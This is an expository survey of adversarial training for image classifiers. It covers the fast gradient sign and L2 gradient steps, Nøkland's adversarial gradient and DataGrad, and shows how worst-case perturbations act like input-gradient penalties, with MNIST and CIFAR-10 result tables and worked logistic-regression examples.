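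The weight-decay control addresses the benefit of adversarial training on clean examples more directly. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the first-layer weights, which for a linear model has an effect somewhat like that of adversarial training. A coefficient of 0.0025, a hundredth of the $\varepsilon$ that worked well for adversarial training, was already too large, and the network got stuck with an error above 5% on the training set. With smaller coefficients the network trained normally, but the penalty did not regularize it. The paper does not report test errors for these runs either.

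A third alternative was to choose a perturbation that changes smoothly with the parameters, so that training could account for how parameter updates would change the perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues tried rotating the input by a small angle towards the gradient, and adding a scaled copy of the gradient instead of its sign. Both methods can produce adversarial examples, but neither regularized the network nearly as well as the fast gradient sign method. They suggested that the network may find these examples easier to handle. The difficulty of the examples therefore seems to have mattered more than accounting for changes in the perturbation.

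The last comparison in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" used 10,000 images of random noise, with every pixel drawn from a normal distribution. A network made an error whenever it gave any digit a probability above one half. An ordinary maxout network was wrong on 98.35% of these "rubbish" images, with an average confidence of 92.8%. The paper also reports training a maxout network that made no such errors and classified real digits as well as before, but its clean test error did not fall significantly. This control is the most informative because it is the one for which the paper compares clean test error. The result suggests that correcting a network's mistakes on strange inputs is not enough to improve it on normal ones. The inputs probably have to be close to real digits.

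### Moving along the gradient

Lyu and colleagues asked what happens if the perturbation has a limited $L_2$ norm instead of a limited max norm. They solved the linear problem for a whole family of norms, of which the sign step is one special case. For the $L_2$ norm the solution is

$$r = \varepsilon\, \frac{\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(\theta, x, y) \rVert_2}$$

The perturbation now points along the gradient itself, so a pixel that strongly affects the loss changes more than one that barely affects it. In the three-pixel example, nearly all of the change would be in the second pixel.

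They tried four perturbation sizes on a small sigmoid network and chose 1. They used the same perturbation size on the original maxout network without further tuning, and it misclassified 78 test digits. The sigmoid network, which had two layers of 600 units and no dropout, misclassified 93, one fewer than the maxout network had with dropout.

| Maxout network on permutation-invariant MNIST | Clean test error |
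|---|---|
| 240 units per layer, dropout | 0.94% |
| 240 units, dropout and sign step (Goodfellow and colleagues) | 0.84% |
| 240 units, dropout and $L_2$ gradient step (Lyu and colleagues) | 0.78% |
| 1,600 units, dropout | 1.14% |
| 1,600 units, dropout and sign step (Goodfellow and colleagues) | 0.782% (mean of five runs) |

The original small network did as well with the $L_2$ step as the much larger one did with the sign step. Lyu and colleagues also used a much smaller perturbation, with an $L_2$ size of 1 compared with 7 for the sign step on these digits. But they gave only one error count for each network, so six fewer misclassified digits than with the sign step at the same network size is not strong evidence that their step is better.

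This good result is a little surprising because Goodfellow and colleagues had found a scaled gradient to be a weak regularizer. The two groups may have scaled it differently. If the program multiplies the gradient by a fixed number, the network can shrink the perturbation by making its loss flat at the training images. Lyu and colleagues divided the gradient by its length, so their perturbation always had the same size.

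Convolutional networks also improved, but by less. On intact MNIST images, a convolutional maxout network with dropout had a test error of 0.45%. The sign step reduced it to 0.41% and the $L_2$ step to 0.39%, so the three results differ by at most six test images. The sign step worked better with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ than with the 0.25 that had suited the fully connected network. On CIFAR-10, a harder task, Lyu and colleagues tested a small convolutional maxout network with the $L_2$ step. Its error fell from 14.05% to 13.26% with 40,000 training images, and from 12.93% to 12.28% with all 50,000. These gains of 79 and 65 test images are more convincing than those on MNIST.

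### Training only on perturbed digits

All the maxout networks used dropout, so the experiments showed that adversarial training could add something to dropout. They did not show how well it would do alone. Nøkland (2015), in *Improving Back-Propagation by Adding an Adversarial Gradient*, tested this in October 2015, and simplified the method further by dropping the clean term from the objective:

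$$F(\theta, x, y) = J\bigl(\theta,\; x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)),\; y\bigr)$$

With $\alpha = 0$, the mixed objective trains the network only on altered digits. The program still runs each clean batch forward and backward, but only to find the signs of the pixel gradients. These extra passes increased the time per epoch by roughly 70% rather than doubling it, probably because the first backward pass no longer has to compute gradients for the weights.

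Nøkland described the difference between the new parameter gradient and the ordinary one as an "adversarial gradient":

$$\nabla G = \nabla F(\theta, x, y) - \nabla J(\theta, x, y)$$

In ordinary training, the weight gradient shrinks as the network fits the training digits and the loss approaches zero. The gradient from adversarial examples does not shrink in the same way, because the sign function moves each pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ even when the pixel gradient is tiny, and the loss on the altered digit may be far from zero. Learning can therefore continue long after the network classifies every clean training digit correctly.

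For the MNIST experiments, Nøkland used networks with two hidden layers and $\varepsilon = 0.08$, about a third of the earlier value. Each network trained for 150 passes through the data, without dropout, weight decay, momentum or early stopping. The reported error is the average over the last ten passes of five runs. The last column of the table lists the earlier published results Nøkland used for comparison.

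| Hidden units | 2 × 400 | 2 × 800 | 2 × 1,200 | Published result without adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.15 ± 0.08% | 1.00 ± 0.05% | **0.95 ± 0.03%** | 1.60% |
| Hyperbolic tangent | 1.04 ± 0.04% | **1.01 ± 0.02%** | 1.07 ± 0.05% | 1.49% |
| Rectified linear | 0.83 ± 0.04% | **0.78 ± 0.03%** | **0.78 ± 0.03%** | 1.40% |

(Logistic and hyperbolic tangent units both squash their weighted sum into a fixed range, from 0 to 1 and from −1 to 1.)

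The best rectified linear networks matched the large maxout network's test error of 0.78% without dropout or maxout units. Even the one with 400 units per layer had a lower error than the 0.95% of a dropout network with 8,192 units per layer. Although the networks trained only on altered digits, their training error on clean digits also fell to zero, so at this perturbation size a network that learns the altered digits also learns the clean ones.

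Nøkland took the clean-error baselines for MNIST from earlier papers, whose networks did not closely match the new ones. *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, by Simard, Steinkraus and Platt (2003), reported the 1.60% for logistic units, using a network with a single hidden layer of 800 units trained on 50,000 digits. The comparison favors the new network, which reached 0.95% with two hidden layers of 1,200 units. The 1.40% baseline for rectified linear units understates the improvement, because it was the error of five networks voting together, and the individual networks averaged 1.62%. A fairer comparison for a single rectified linear network with 800 units per layer would be a fall from 1.62% to 0.78%, which is larger than the one Nøkland claimed.

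More seriously, Nøkland used the test set in the first experiments and switched to a validation set only later. Some early choices may therefore have suited the test set's 10,000 digits, which would make the reported errors a little too low. The public code repository *AdversarialGradient* provides a rough check. It reimplements the method for a network with 400 rectified linear units per layer and chooses the stopping point by validation error. Its test error was about 0.93%, compared with Nøkland's 0.83%, but it also uses a different optimizer and a larger batch size, which could explain the difference. Ordinary networks twice as wide had an error of 1.62%, so the reimplementation still reproduced most of the improvement.

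Nøkland also tested the networks on adversarial digits made for a separate, ordinary network. At $\varepsilon = 0.25$, another ordinary network misclassified 22% of them and an adversarially trained one 4%. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the figures were 47% and 18%. These error rates are much lower than the maxout network's 89.4%, partly because the examples were made for a different network from the one being tested. Adversarial training also made the first-layer weights more localized, as it had in the maxout network, and they looked more like pen strokes. The hidden layers became sparser, and the share of units with an output of exactly zero rose from 39% to 61%.

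### Mixed results on photographs

The results on CIFAR-10 were less uniform. Nøkland trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 3,000 rectified linear units, and a convolutional network copied from earlier work on dropout. This time Nøkland ran new baselines under the same conditions, and each figure is an average of five runs. Nøkland prepared the images in two ways. Simple scaling subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation of the whole dataset. Whitening removes the correlations between pixels, so that large areas of similar colour count for less and fine detail counts for more.

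| Network and training | Error, whitened images | Error, simple scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, no dropout | 62.72% | 40.57% |
| Fully connected, dropout | 55.45% | 39.51% |
| Fully connected, adversarial | 55.87% | **38.87%** |
| Fully connected, adversarial and dropout | **52.79%** | 39.00% |
| Convolutional, no dropout | 14.50% | **15.65%** |
| Convolutional, dropout | 12.97% | 15.95% |
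| Convolutional, adversarial | 13.62% | 17.09% |
| Convolutional, adversarial and dropout | **12.55%** | 16.00% |

Adversarial training reduced the fully connected network's error on both whitened and simply scaled images, by about as much as dropout did. On whitened images, error fell from 62.72% to 55.87%, but whitening made this network far worse overall, so nobody would choose that setting in practice. With simple scaling, error fell by 1.7 percentage points.

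The convolutional network is more relevant because it made less than half as many mistakes. On whitened images, adversarial training reduced its error from 14.50% to 13.62%. Dropout alone did better, and the two together did best. With simple scaling, adversarial training raised the error from 15.65% to 17.09%, an increase of 144 mistakes on 10,000 test images and several times the variation between runs. Dropout also made that network slightly worse, so the problem was not limited to adversarial examples.

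The size of the perturbation may be part of the explanation. Nøkland increased it gradually until the validation error was lowest, and arrived at 0.03 for the fully connected network and 0.01 for the convolutional one. But each network has only one value, which may not suit both whitened and unwhitened images. Whitening changes the distances between images and the directions that separate the classes, so a change of 0.01 per pixel can have a small effect on one kind of input and a large effect on the other. The gains that Lyu and colleagues reported on CIFAR-10 are consistent with the table's results for whitened images, since they followed the procedure of the original maxout experiments, for which Goodfellow and colleagues had whitened the images.

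### Pushing the boundary away from the data

These results don't explain why training on unnatural inputs helps with natural ones. Nøkland suggested that the method increases the *margin*, the distance between a training example and the nearest point where the network's answer changes.

In a network that separates two classes, A and B, the boundary between them is the set of inputs for which the two outputs are equal. When ordinary training processes an example from A, it raises the output for A and lowers the output for B at that one point, which moves the boundary until the example is on the correct side. The boundary can still be very close to the example, so a low loss there does not guarantee a low loss a short distance away.

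Adversarial training moves each example approximately towards the nearest decision boundary, then trains the network to classify the moved example correctly. If this succeeds, the boundary lies beyond the moved example, and so further from the original than before. On the next pass, the nearest part of the boundary may lie in another direction, and training pushes that part back. Over many passes, the margin grows in each direction where it was small, until the pushes from neighbouring examples of different classes balance.

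A support vector machine, one of the main rivals of neural networks at the time, follows a similar principle. It chooses the boundary with the largest margin, on the reasoning that a new example will usually be close to the training examples of its class and so fall on the correct side. Random noise also widens margins, but in all directions. Nøkland argued that this wastes a network's limited capacity, which it should use on the directions in which the boundary is closest.

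The explanation fits several earlier findings. Rubbish images lie far from any digit, so learning to reject them barely changes the boundaries between digits, and test error stays the same. Keeping a boundary away from every training example requires a more complicated function than putting each example on the correct side, which would explain why the maxout network had to be larger to fit its adversarial examples.

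Nøkland offered this only as speculation and did not measure any margins. The argument also works only while the perturbation is small compared with the gap between the classes. If $\varepsilon$ is large enough to move an example from A into B's true region, training will push the boundary the wrong way and cause new mistakes. That could be why convolutional networks needed smaller steps than fully connected ones, and why even a step of 0.01 per pixel did harm on the simply scaled photographs.

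## Why a worst-case perturbation acts like a penalty

Nøkland's argument about margins was informal, but for a simple enough classifier we can calculate exactly how training on the worst perturbation changes the loss. This training acts like a penalty on the weights, except that its size depends on how well the model already classifies each example. For deep networks the calculation is only approximate, but it shows how similar adversarial training is to regularizers from the early 1990s.

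### Logistic regression, where the calculation is exact

Goodfellow and colleagues did the calculation for logistic regression, a model with no hidden layers that separates two classes. The label $y$ is $1$ or $-1$, and the model predicts class 1 when $w^\top x + b$ is positive. Multiplying that sum by the label gives a number we can call the score margin:

$$m = y\,(w^\top x + b)$$

The score margin $m$ is positive when the model is right, and larger when the model is more confident in the correct label. The probability of the correct label is $P = 1/(1+e^{-m})$, and the loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$.

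The loss depends on the input only through $m$, so the worst perturbation is the one that lowers $m$ the most. If every coordinate of the input can move by $\varepsilon$, each should move against its own weight. This gives $r = -\varepsilon\, y\, \mathrm{sign}(w)$, which is the fast gradient sign step. Coordinate $i$ lowers $m$ by $\varepsilon |w_i|$, and all of them together lower it by $\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$. Training on the worst perturbation therefore minimizes

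$$\log\Bigl(1 + e^{-(m \,-\, \varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1)}\Bigr)$$

An ordinary $L_1$ penalty would instead add $\lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$ to the loss from outside. (Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, noticed that the formula in the 2014 paper lacks a label, so that for one of the two classes the perturbation would make the example easier. The version above is the corrected one.)

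For example, if $w = (2, -1, 0.5)$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the absolute values of the weights sum to 3.5, so the perturbation lowers every score margin by 0.35.

| Score margin | Clean loss | Loss after perturbation | Rise | $L_1$ penalty, coefficient 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (confidently wrong) | 3.049 | 3.384 | 0.336 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.420 | 0.107 | 0.35 |
| 5 (confidently right) | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.35 |

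### When the penalty fades

The rise in the loss is roughly $(1-P)\,\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$. The factor $1-P$ is close to zero when the model is confident and right, so the penalty almost disappears, and close to one when the model is confident and wrong, so nearly the full penalty applies. Goodfellow and colleagues considered $L_1$ weight decay more pessimistic than adversarial training because its penalty remains even when the model is confident and right.

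The same factor, $1-P$, determines how much each example changes the weights during training. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) uses logistic regression to compare this effect for easy and hard examples. In the example above, the perturbation raises $1-P$ from 0.27 to 0.34 at a score margin of 1 (the harder case), but only from 0.007 to 0.009 at a score margin of 5 (the easier case). Most of the extra effect that adversarial training has on the weights therefore comes from the harder case.

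The two penalties also treat large weights differently. Suppose we multiply $w$ and $b$ by ten. For the example with score margin 1, the perturbed score margin grows from 0.65 to 6.5 and the adversarial loss falls from 0.42 to 0.0015, while the $L_1$ penalty grows from 0.35 to 3.5. Adversarial training does not penalize large weights as such. Scaling up the weights lowers the loss on an example when $m / \lVert w \rVert_1$, its max-norm distance to the decision boundary, is larger than $\varepsilon$. Nøkland's margin argument is therefore literally true for a linear model.

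The same arithmetic shows why adversarial training can worsen underfitting. At score margin 1, the example is 0.286 from the boundary. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.3, the perturbation moves it to the wrong side, where larger weights increase its loss. If the model cannot move the boundary away without misclassifying other examples, it can only shrink its weights, which makes all its predictions less confident.

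A model that separates handwritten 3s from 7s runs into this problem quickly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model that misclassified 1.6% of clean digits and 99% of digits perturbed by a sign step of 0.25. When Galloway and colleagues trained the same kind of model on examples perturbed by that amount, the penalty stayed active, with most examples remaining on the steep part of the loss curve for much of the training. The model's final error was about 4% on clean digits and 29% on perturbed ones. Strong $L_2$ weight decay, starting from weights equal to the average 3 minus the average 7, also gave about 4% error on clean digits, but 59% on perturbed ones.

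Galloway and colleagues described adversarial training geometrically as shifting every example a fixed distance towards the wrong side of the boundary, and weight decay as stretching the loss curve so that it bends more gradually. They preferred weight decay because it remains stable at any strength, whereas a large enough shift puts all the data on the wrong side. However, both methods increased the linear digit classifier's error on clean examples. Such a classifier has little overfitting to correct, so it is a poor test for the benefit seen in maxout networks.

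With more than two classes, an $L_1$ penalty overestimates the damage a perturbation can do even more, because it treats the weights of each class as though one perturbation could do maximum damage to every class at once, which is usually impossible. Hidden layers increase the overestimate, which may be why the $L_1$ control on the maxout network failed even with a coefficient one hundredth of $\varepsilon$.

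### Any norm and any network

Lyu and colleagues extended the result to deep networks and to other limits on the perturbation. The $p$-norm of a perturbation $r$ is $\bigl(\sum_i |r_i|^p\bigr)^{1/p}$, which includes the $L_1$ and $L_2$ norms and, as $p$ goes to infinity, the max norm. In the linear approximation, the worst perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ maximizes $\sum_i r_i g_i$, where $g = \nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)$ is the input gradient.

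They solved this with a Lagrange multiplier, the standard tool for maximizing one quantity while holding another fixed. At the best $r$, no small change that keeps $\lVert r \rVert_p$ the same can increase the sum. That requires each $|g_i|$ to be proportional to $|r_i|^{p-1}$, with $r_i$ and $g_i$ having the same sign. Scaling the solution to size $\varepsilon$ gives

$$r_i = \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(g_i) \left( \frac{|g_i|}{\lVert g \rVert_q} \right)^{\frac{1}{p-1}}, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1$$

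If we multiply each $r_i$ by $g_i$ and add up the results, everything cancels except $\varepsilon \lVert g \rVert_q$. Therefore

$$\max_{\lVert r \rVert_p \le \varepsilon} J(\theta, x + r, y) \;\approx\; J(\theta, x, y) + \varepsilon\, \lVert \nabla_x J(\theta, x, y) \rVert_q$$

The $q$-norm is the *dual norm* of the $p$-norm, meaning the largest dot product that a vector can have with any perturbation of size one. The dual of the max norm is the $L_1$ norm, the dual of the $L_1$ norm is the max norm, and the $L_2$ norm is its own dual. For an input with two coordinates, gradient $(0.3, -0.4)$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the results are:

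| Norm that limits $r$ | Worst perturbation | Dual norm of the gradient | Predicted rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$ | $(0.1, -0.1)$ | $0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7$ | 0.07 |
| $L_2$ | $(0.06, -0.08)$ | $\sqrt{0.09 + 0.16} = 0.5$ | 0.05 |
| $L_1$ | $(0, -0.1)$ | $0.4$ | 0.04 |

Training on the worst perturbation is therefore approximately the same as adding an *input-gradient penalty*, a term that grows with the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the input. In logistic regression this gradient is $-(1-P)\,y\,w$. Its $L_1$ norm is $(1-P)\lVert w \rVert_1$, the same penalty as before, which fades as $P$, the predicted probability of the correct label, approaches 1.

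When the objective also includes the clean loss, the penalty is weaker. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) derives a weight of $\varepsilon/2$ for training on equal numbers of clean and adversarial examples. By this formula, the maxout experiments with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ had a penalty weight of 0.125.

*On the human-recognizability phenomenon of adversarially trained deep image classifiers* (2021) notes that the $L_1$ norm of a gradient is at least as large as its $L_2$ norm, which is at least as large as its largest entry, and concludes that training against max-norm perturbations smooths the loss the most. This holds when $\varepsilon$ is the same for each norm, but it seldom is in practice. If all 784 pixels of a digit have a gradient of magnitude $a$, a sign step of 0.25 adds $196a$ to the loss, while an $L_2$ step of size 1, which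 Lyu and colleagues used, adds only $28a$.

Lyu and colleagues chose the $L_2$ version for theoretical reasons. They thought the $L_1$ penalty was unnatural because it treats some directions differently from others, and they objected that the max-norm penalty acts on only one coordinate at a time. The $L_2$ version produced the 0.78% maxout result and the improvement on CIFAR-10. The paper gives the baseline for CIFAR-10 as 12.93% in one table and 13.08% in another, so the improvement was between 65 and 80 test images.

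### Where the approximation fails

The penalty formula treats the loss as a straight line between $x$ and $x + r$. The largest term it leaves out is $\tfrac{1}{2} r^\top H r$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. This term depends on the curvature of the loss and grows with the square of $\varepsilon$. Logistic regression shows how quickly it comes to matter, even though the model itself is linear, because the loss still curves:

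| Score margin | $\varepsilon$ | Rise predicted by the gradient | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.094 | 0.107 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 2.27 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.023 | 0.195 |

In the last row, the example looks almost safe at its original position, so the gradient predicts only about an eighth of the actual increase in loss. *L 1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense* (2019) repeats a related objection to gradient penalties, that they constrain the network only very close to the training examples.

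The slope of a deep network's loss can also change abruptly. Suppose that as one input increases, the loss rises with slope 0.1 for the first 0.05 and with slope 10 after that, because a rectified linear unit has switched on. A gradient penalty with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ adds 0.01. A sign step of 0.1 crosses the kink and raises the loss by 0.505, so training on the perturbed input strongly pushes the network to move the kink or flatten the slope beyond it. The two methods are similar for small perturbations but can be quite different regularizers at the sizes used on MNIST.

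Lyu and colleagues tried to include the missing term for the $L_2$ step. By approximating $H$ with products of first derivatives, they arrived at

$$J + \varepsilon \lVert g \rVert_2 + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2} \lVert g \rVert_2^2$$

The approximation ignores the curvature of the output probabilities. In logistic regression, this makes the second-order term too small by a factor of $P/(1-P)$, which is about 2.7 at a score margin of 1 and 148 at a score margin of 5.

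### Double backpropagation and random noise

Lyu and colleagues believed that they had the first general method for penalizing the gradient of the loss with respect to the input in complex models. In fact Drucker and Le Cun (1991), in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, had proposed such a penalty more than twenty years earlier. They wanted small changes in the input to cause only small changes in the output, and reported that their method, *double backpropagation*, improved generalization in character recognition. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (2019) gives the classical penalty as the squared $L_2$ norm of the input gradient, so the objective is

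$$J(\theta, x, y) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \lVert \nabla_x J(\theta, x, y) \rVert_2^2$$

To minimize this penalty, the program first runs the ordinary backward pass down to the input to get the gradient. It then treats that whole calculation as a larger network whose output is the penalty, and differentiates it with respect to the weights using a second round of backpropagation. The resulting networks had smaller weights, which kept their units in the nearly linear part of their range more of the time. This is a little surprising, given that Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to too much linearity.

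The squared norm also has an adversarial interpretation. Suppose that, instead of limiting the size of $r$, we subtract $\lVert r \rVert_2^2 / 2\lambda$ from the damage. The best choice is then $r = \lambda g$, and the result is $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert g \rVert_2^2$, exactly the classical penalty. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) derives squared penalties this way. *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024) generalizes the argument, so that a designer can pick a penalty on the gradient and work out which function of $r$ to subtract.

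Random noise also leads to a penalty. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, added a small random vector to each input. The vector's coordinates were uncorrelated, each with mean zero and variance $\eta^2$. The first-order change in the network's outputs averages to zero over the noise, but the second-order part of the error does not. That part contains the squared slopes of the outputs, plus a term that multiplies each output's curvature by its error.

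The curvature term is awkward, as it can be negative without limit, and Bishop's main contribution was to show that training can ignore it. At the minimum, a sufficiently flexible network outputs the average target for each input, apart from a correction of order $\eta^2$, so the errors average out. For half the squared error, training with noise is then equivalent to adding

$$\frac{\eta^2}{2} \sum_k \sum_i \left( \frac{\partial f_k}{\partial x_i} \right)^2$$

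to the loss of each example, where $f_k$ is the network's $k$-th output. (Tikhonov regularization is the general name for penalties on squared derivatives of a function.) For cross-entropy with logistic outputs, each squared slope is also divided by $f_k(1-f_k)$. The result holds for small noise and large datasets. Wu and Moody (1996), in *A Smoothing Regularizer for Feedforward and Recurrent Neural Networks*, derived a similar penalty for networks that process sequences, starting from the requirement that predictions should withstand perturbations of the training data.

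Bishop's penalty is proportional to the square of the noise size, whereas the adversarial penalty is proportional to $\varepsilon$, so random noise has a much weaker effect when perturbations are small. In the same logistic model, at score margin 1, moving each input up or down by 0.1 at random raises the loss by about 0.005 on average, according to Bishop's formula. The worst perturbation raises it by 0.107, about twenty times as much.

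Noise can still reduce clean error, since one can use more of it. Lyu and colleagues compare results on permutation-invariant MNIST and list a rectified linear network trained with dropout and Gaussian noise at 0.85% error, close to the 0.84% of the first adversarially trained maxout network. The networks differ, so the comparison is not controlled, but it gives some reason to doubt that the gain on clean digits required adversarial examples.

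Lyu and colleagues also tested whether their gradient training protected against noise. When they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to the MNIST test digits, the fully connected maxout network's error was 2.42% with ordinary training and 1.29% with gradient training. On CIFAR-10, with the same amount of noise, the errors were 16.88% and 16.80%, so gradient training gave almost no protection.

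### Contractive penalties

A penalty can also act on the network's internal representation instead of its loss. An autoencoder is a network that encodes an input as a list of hidden activations $h$ and reconstructs the input from them. In 2011 Salah Rifai and colleagues introduced the contractive autoencoder, which adds a penalty on the Jacobian $\partial h / \partial x$, the matrix of derivatives of every hidden activation with respect to every input. The penalty makes $h$ less sensitive to small changes in the input, but $h$ must still reflect the changes that distinguish one training image from another, because the network has to reconstruct the input from it.

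The manifold tangent classifier builds on this and had an error of 0.81% on permutation-invariant MNIST. For each training image, it finds the few directions in which a contractive autoencoder's representation changes most, and treats them as the ways digits naturally vary, such as a slight change of slant. It then penalizes changes in the classifier's output along those directions. Adversarial training instead uses the loss to choose its direction, whether or not real digits vary that way.

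Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, applied the contractive idea to a whole classifier. Ideally, they would have penalized the Jacobian of the final output $f$ with respect to the input, but they judged this too expensive to compute. They penalized each layer separately:

$$J(\theta, x, y) + \sum_{j} \lambda_j \left\lVert \frac{\partial h_j}{\partial h_{j-1}} \right\rVert_F$$

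Here $h_j$ is the output of layer $j$, $h_0$ is the input, and the Frobenius norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Making every layer less sensitive makes the whole network less sensitive, as with the layers' Lipschitz constants.

The shortcut has a cost. If one layer doubles a signal and the next halves it, the network as a whole has magnified nothing, but the layerwise penalty still charges for the doubling. Gu and Rigazio acknowledged that it limits what the network can represent and doesn't guarantee the best solution to the original problem. Their MNIST results, with networks they called deep contractive networks, were as follows:

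| Network | Clean error, original | Clean error, contractive | Adversarial distortion, original | Adversarial distortion, contractive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 100 units | 1.8% | 2.3% | 0.084 | 0.107 |
| Two layers of 200 units | 1.6% | 2.0% | 0.087 | 0.102 |
| Autoencoder with classifier | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.098 | 0.106 |
| Convolutional | 0.9% | 1.2% | 0.095 | 0.106 |

The penalty somewhat increased adversarial distortion, the average size of the perturbations needed to fool the network, but the search still found adversarial examples for every digit. Clean error rose in three of the four networks and stayed the same in the other. Gu and Rigazio described the loss of accuracy as insignificant. That understates the loss in the first network, which made about fifty more mistakes on 10,000 digits.

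Adding Gaussian noise to the inputs worked nearly as well. For the network with 200 units per layer, it gave a clean error of 1.8% and a distortion of 0.095. So reducing a network's sensitivity to its input does not automatically reduce its test error. One possible reason is that a contractive penalty, like $L_1$ weight decay, penalizes sensitivity even where the network is already correct by a wide margin. The layerwise approximation could also explain the result, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

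### DataGrad: the penalty as a finite difference

Ororbia, Kifer and Giles (2016), in *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization*, found a cheap way to train with a penalty on the full input gradient, and argued that most earlier forms of adversarial training had been doing this all along. Their framework, DataGrad, minimizes

$$J(\theta, x, y) + \lambda\, R\bigl(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\bigr)$$

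where $R$ is any function that measures the size of the gradient. (The full version allows several losses, each with its own penalty.) The difficulty is that training needs the derivative of the penalty with respect to the weights, which involves a second derivative of $J$ for every pairing of a weight with a pixel. *Differentiating Functions of the Jacobian*, a conference paper from 1999, had already worked out how to calculate such derivatives exactly without building the whole matrix.

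Ororbia and colleagues approximated them with two ordinary gradients. Let $v$ be the derivative of $R$ at the current input gradient $g$. If $R$ is the $L_1$ norm, $v$ is $\mathrm{sign}(g)$, and if $R$ is the squared $L_2$ norm, $v$ is $2g$. The quantity they need is the rate at which the weight gradient changes as the input moves along $v$, and a small step of length $\phi$ gives an estimate:

$$\nabla_\theta R \approx \frac{\nabla_\theta J(\theta, x + \phi v, y) - \nabla_\theta J(\theta, x, y)}{\phi}$$

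With the $L_1$ norm, $x + \phi v$ is the fast gradient sign example. Adding $\lambda$ times this estimate to the ordinary gradient gives

$$\Bigl(1 - \frac{\lambda}{\phi}\Bigr) \nabla_\theta J(\theta, x, y) + \frac{\lambda}{\phi}\, \nabla_\theta J(\theta, x + \phi v, y)$$

This is the same update as for the mixed objective of Goodfellow and colleagues, with $\alpha = 1 - \lambda/\phi$ and $\varepsilon = \phi$. DataGrad's finite difference requires treating the perturbation as a constant when differentiating, which Goodfellow and colleagues had already done in what had looked like a simplification. Nøkland's version, which trains only on perturbed digits, is the case $\lambda = \phi$.

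For their experiments on permutation-invariant MNIST, Ororbia and colleagues used three hidden layers of 784 rectified linear units without dropout or momentum. The best version of each method had these errors on clean test digits:

| Regularizer | Clean test error |
|---|---|
| None | 2.01% |
| DataGrad, squared $L_2$ norm of the gradient | 1.69% |
| $L_1$ norm of the weights | 1.59% |
| $L_2$ norm of the weights | 1.55% |
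| DataGrad, $L_1$ norm of the gradient | **1.17%** |

The $L_1$ version misclassified about forty fewer digits than either form of weight decay. This is good evidence for it in this network, though its error is still well above the 0.78% of the best adversarially trained networks. The squared $L_2$ version did worse than weight decay. Its perturbation $2\phi g$ shrinks as the gradient shrinks, which may also have been the weakness of the scaled gradients that Goodfellow and colleagues tried.

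The appendix contains a less obvious result. Ororbia and colleagues tried three values of the step $\phi$ for each of three penalty weights, and the clean errors for the $L_1$ version were:

| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | $\phi = 0.01$ | $\phi = 0.05$ | $\phi = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.75% | 1.43% | 1.53% |
| 0.001 | 1.97% | 1.30% | 1.38% |
| 0.01 | 1.64% | 1.38% | 1.17% |

A smaller step should estimate the gradient penalty more accurately, so if the penalty explained the whole benefit, $\phi = 0.01$ should do at least as well as the larger steps. Instead, it did worst at every penalty weight. The results seem to come from single runs, so the exact differences mean little, but the pattern suggests that part of the benefit comes from training at points some distance from the data, which a penalty on the slope at the data cannot reproduce. Ororbia and colleagues suspected that the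 adversarial examples helped much as a larger dataset would.

They obtained their lowest error, 0.97%, by combining DataGrad with a second task, in which the network judged how far each digit had been rotated. With the second task but without DataGrad, the error was 2.00%. Rotating the digits uses the spatial arrangement of the pixels, so this result is not comparable with others on the permutation-invariant benchmark.

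### Gradient penalties in later networks

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, proved a version of the link for stronger training methods that take several gradient steps to find each perturbation. If the loss compares the network's outputs on clean and perturbed inputs, this training is equivalent to penalizing the largest factor by which the network can stretch a small change at each data point. This penalty depends on the data, whereas the spectral norm penalty limits how much each weight matrix can stretch any possible input.

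*The Easy Path to Robustness* (2025) compared average input-gradient norms in normally and adversarially trained models, and found fewer examples with small norms after adversarial training. This doesn't fit the simple picture in which adversarial training makes the input gradients of the loss smaller. The factor $1-P$ probably explains the discrepancy. In the logistic model, an example with score margin 5 has a gradient whose $L_1$ norm is 0.023. Halving all the weights makes the model half as steep but also less confident, and the norm rises to 0.13. The gradient of the loss depends on both steepness and confidence, so a small gradient may only mean that the model is very confident.

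Penalizing the outputs avoids that problem, and *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* describes an efficient way to do this that also widens the margins between classes. But rectified linear networks raise another difficulty, described in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), which uses double backpropagation to stop a model from relying on chosen features. In a rectified linear network, the slope of an output is constant until some unit switches on or off, so a small change in a bias usually leaves the slope unchanged. A penalty on the slope therefore gives the biases no training signal. A finite perturbation can cross the points where units switch, so training on it can move those points.

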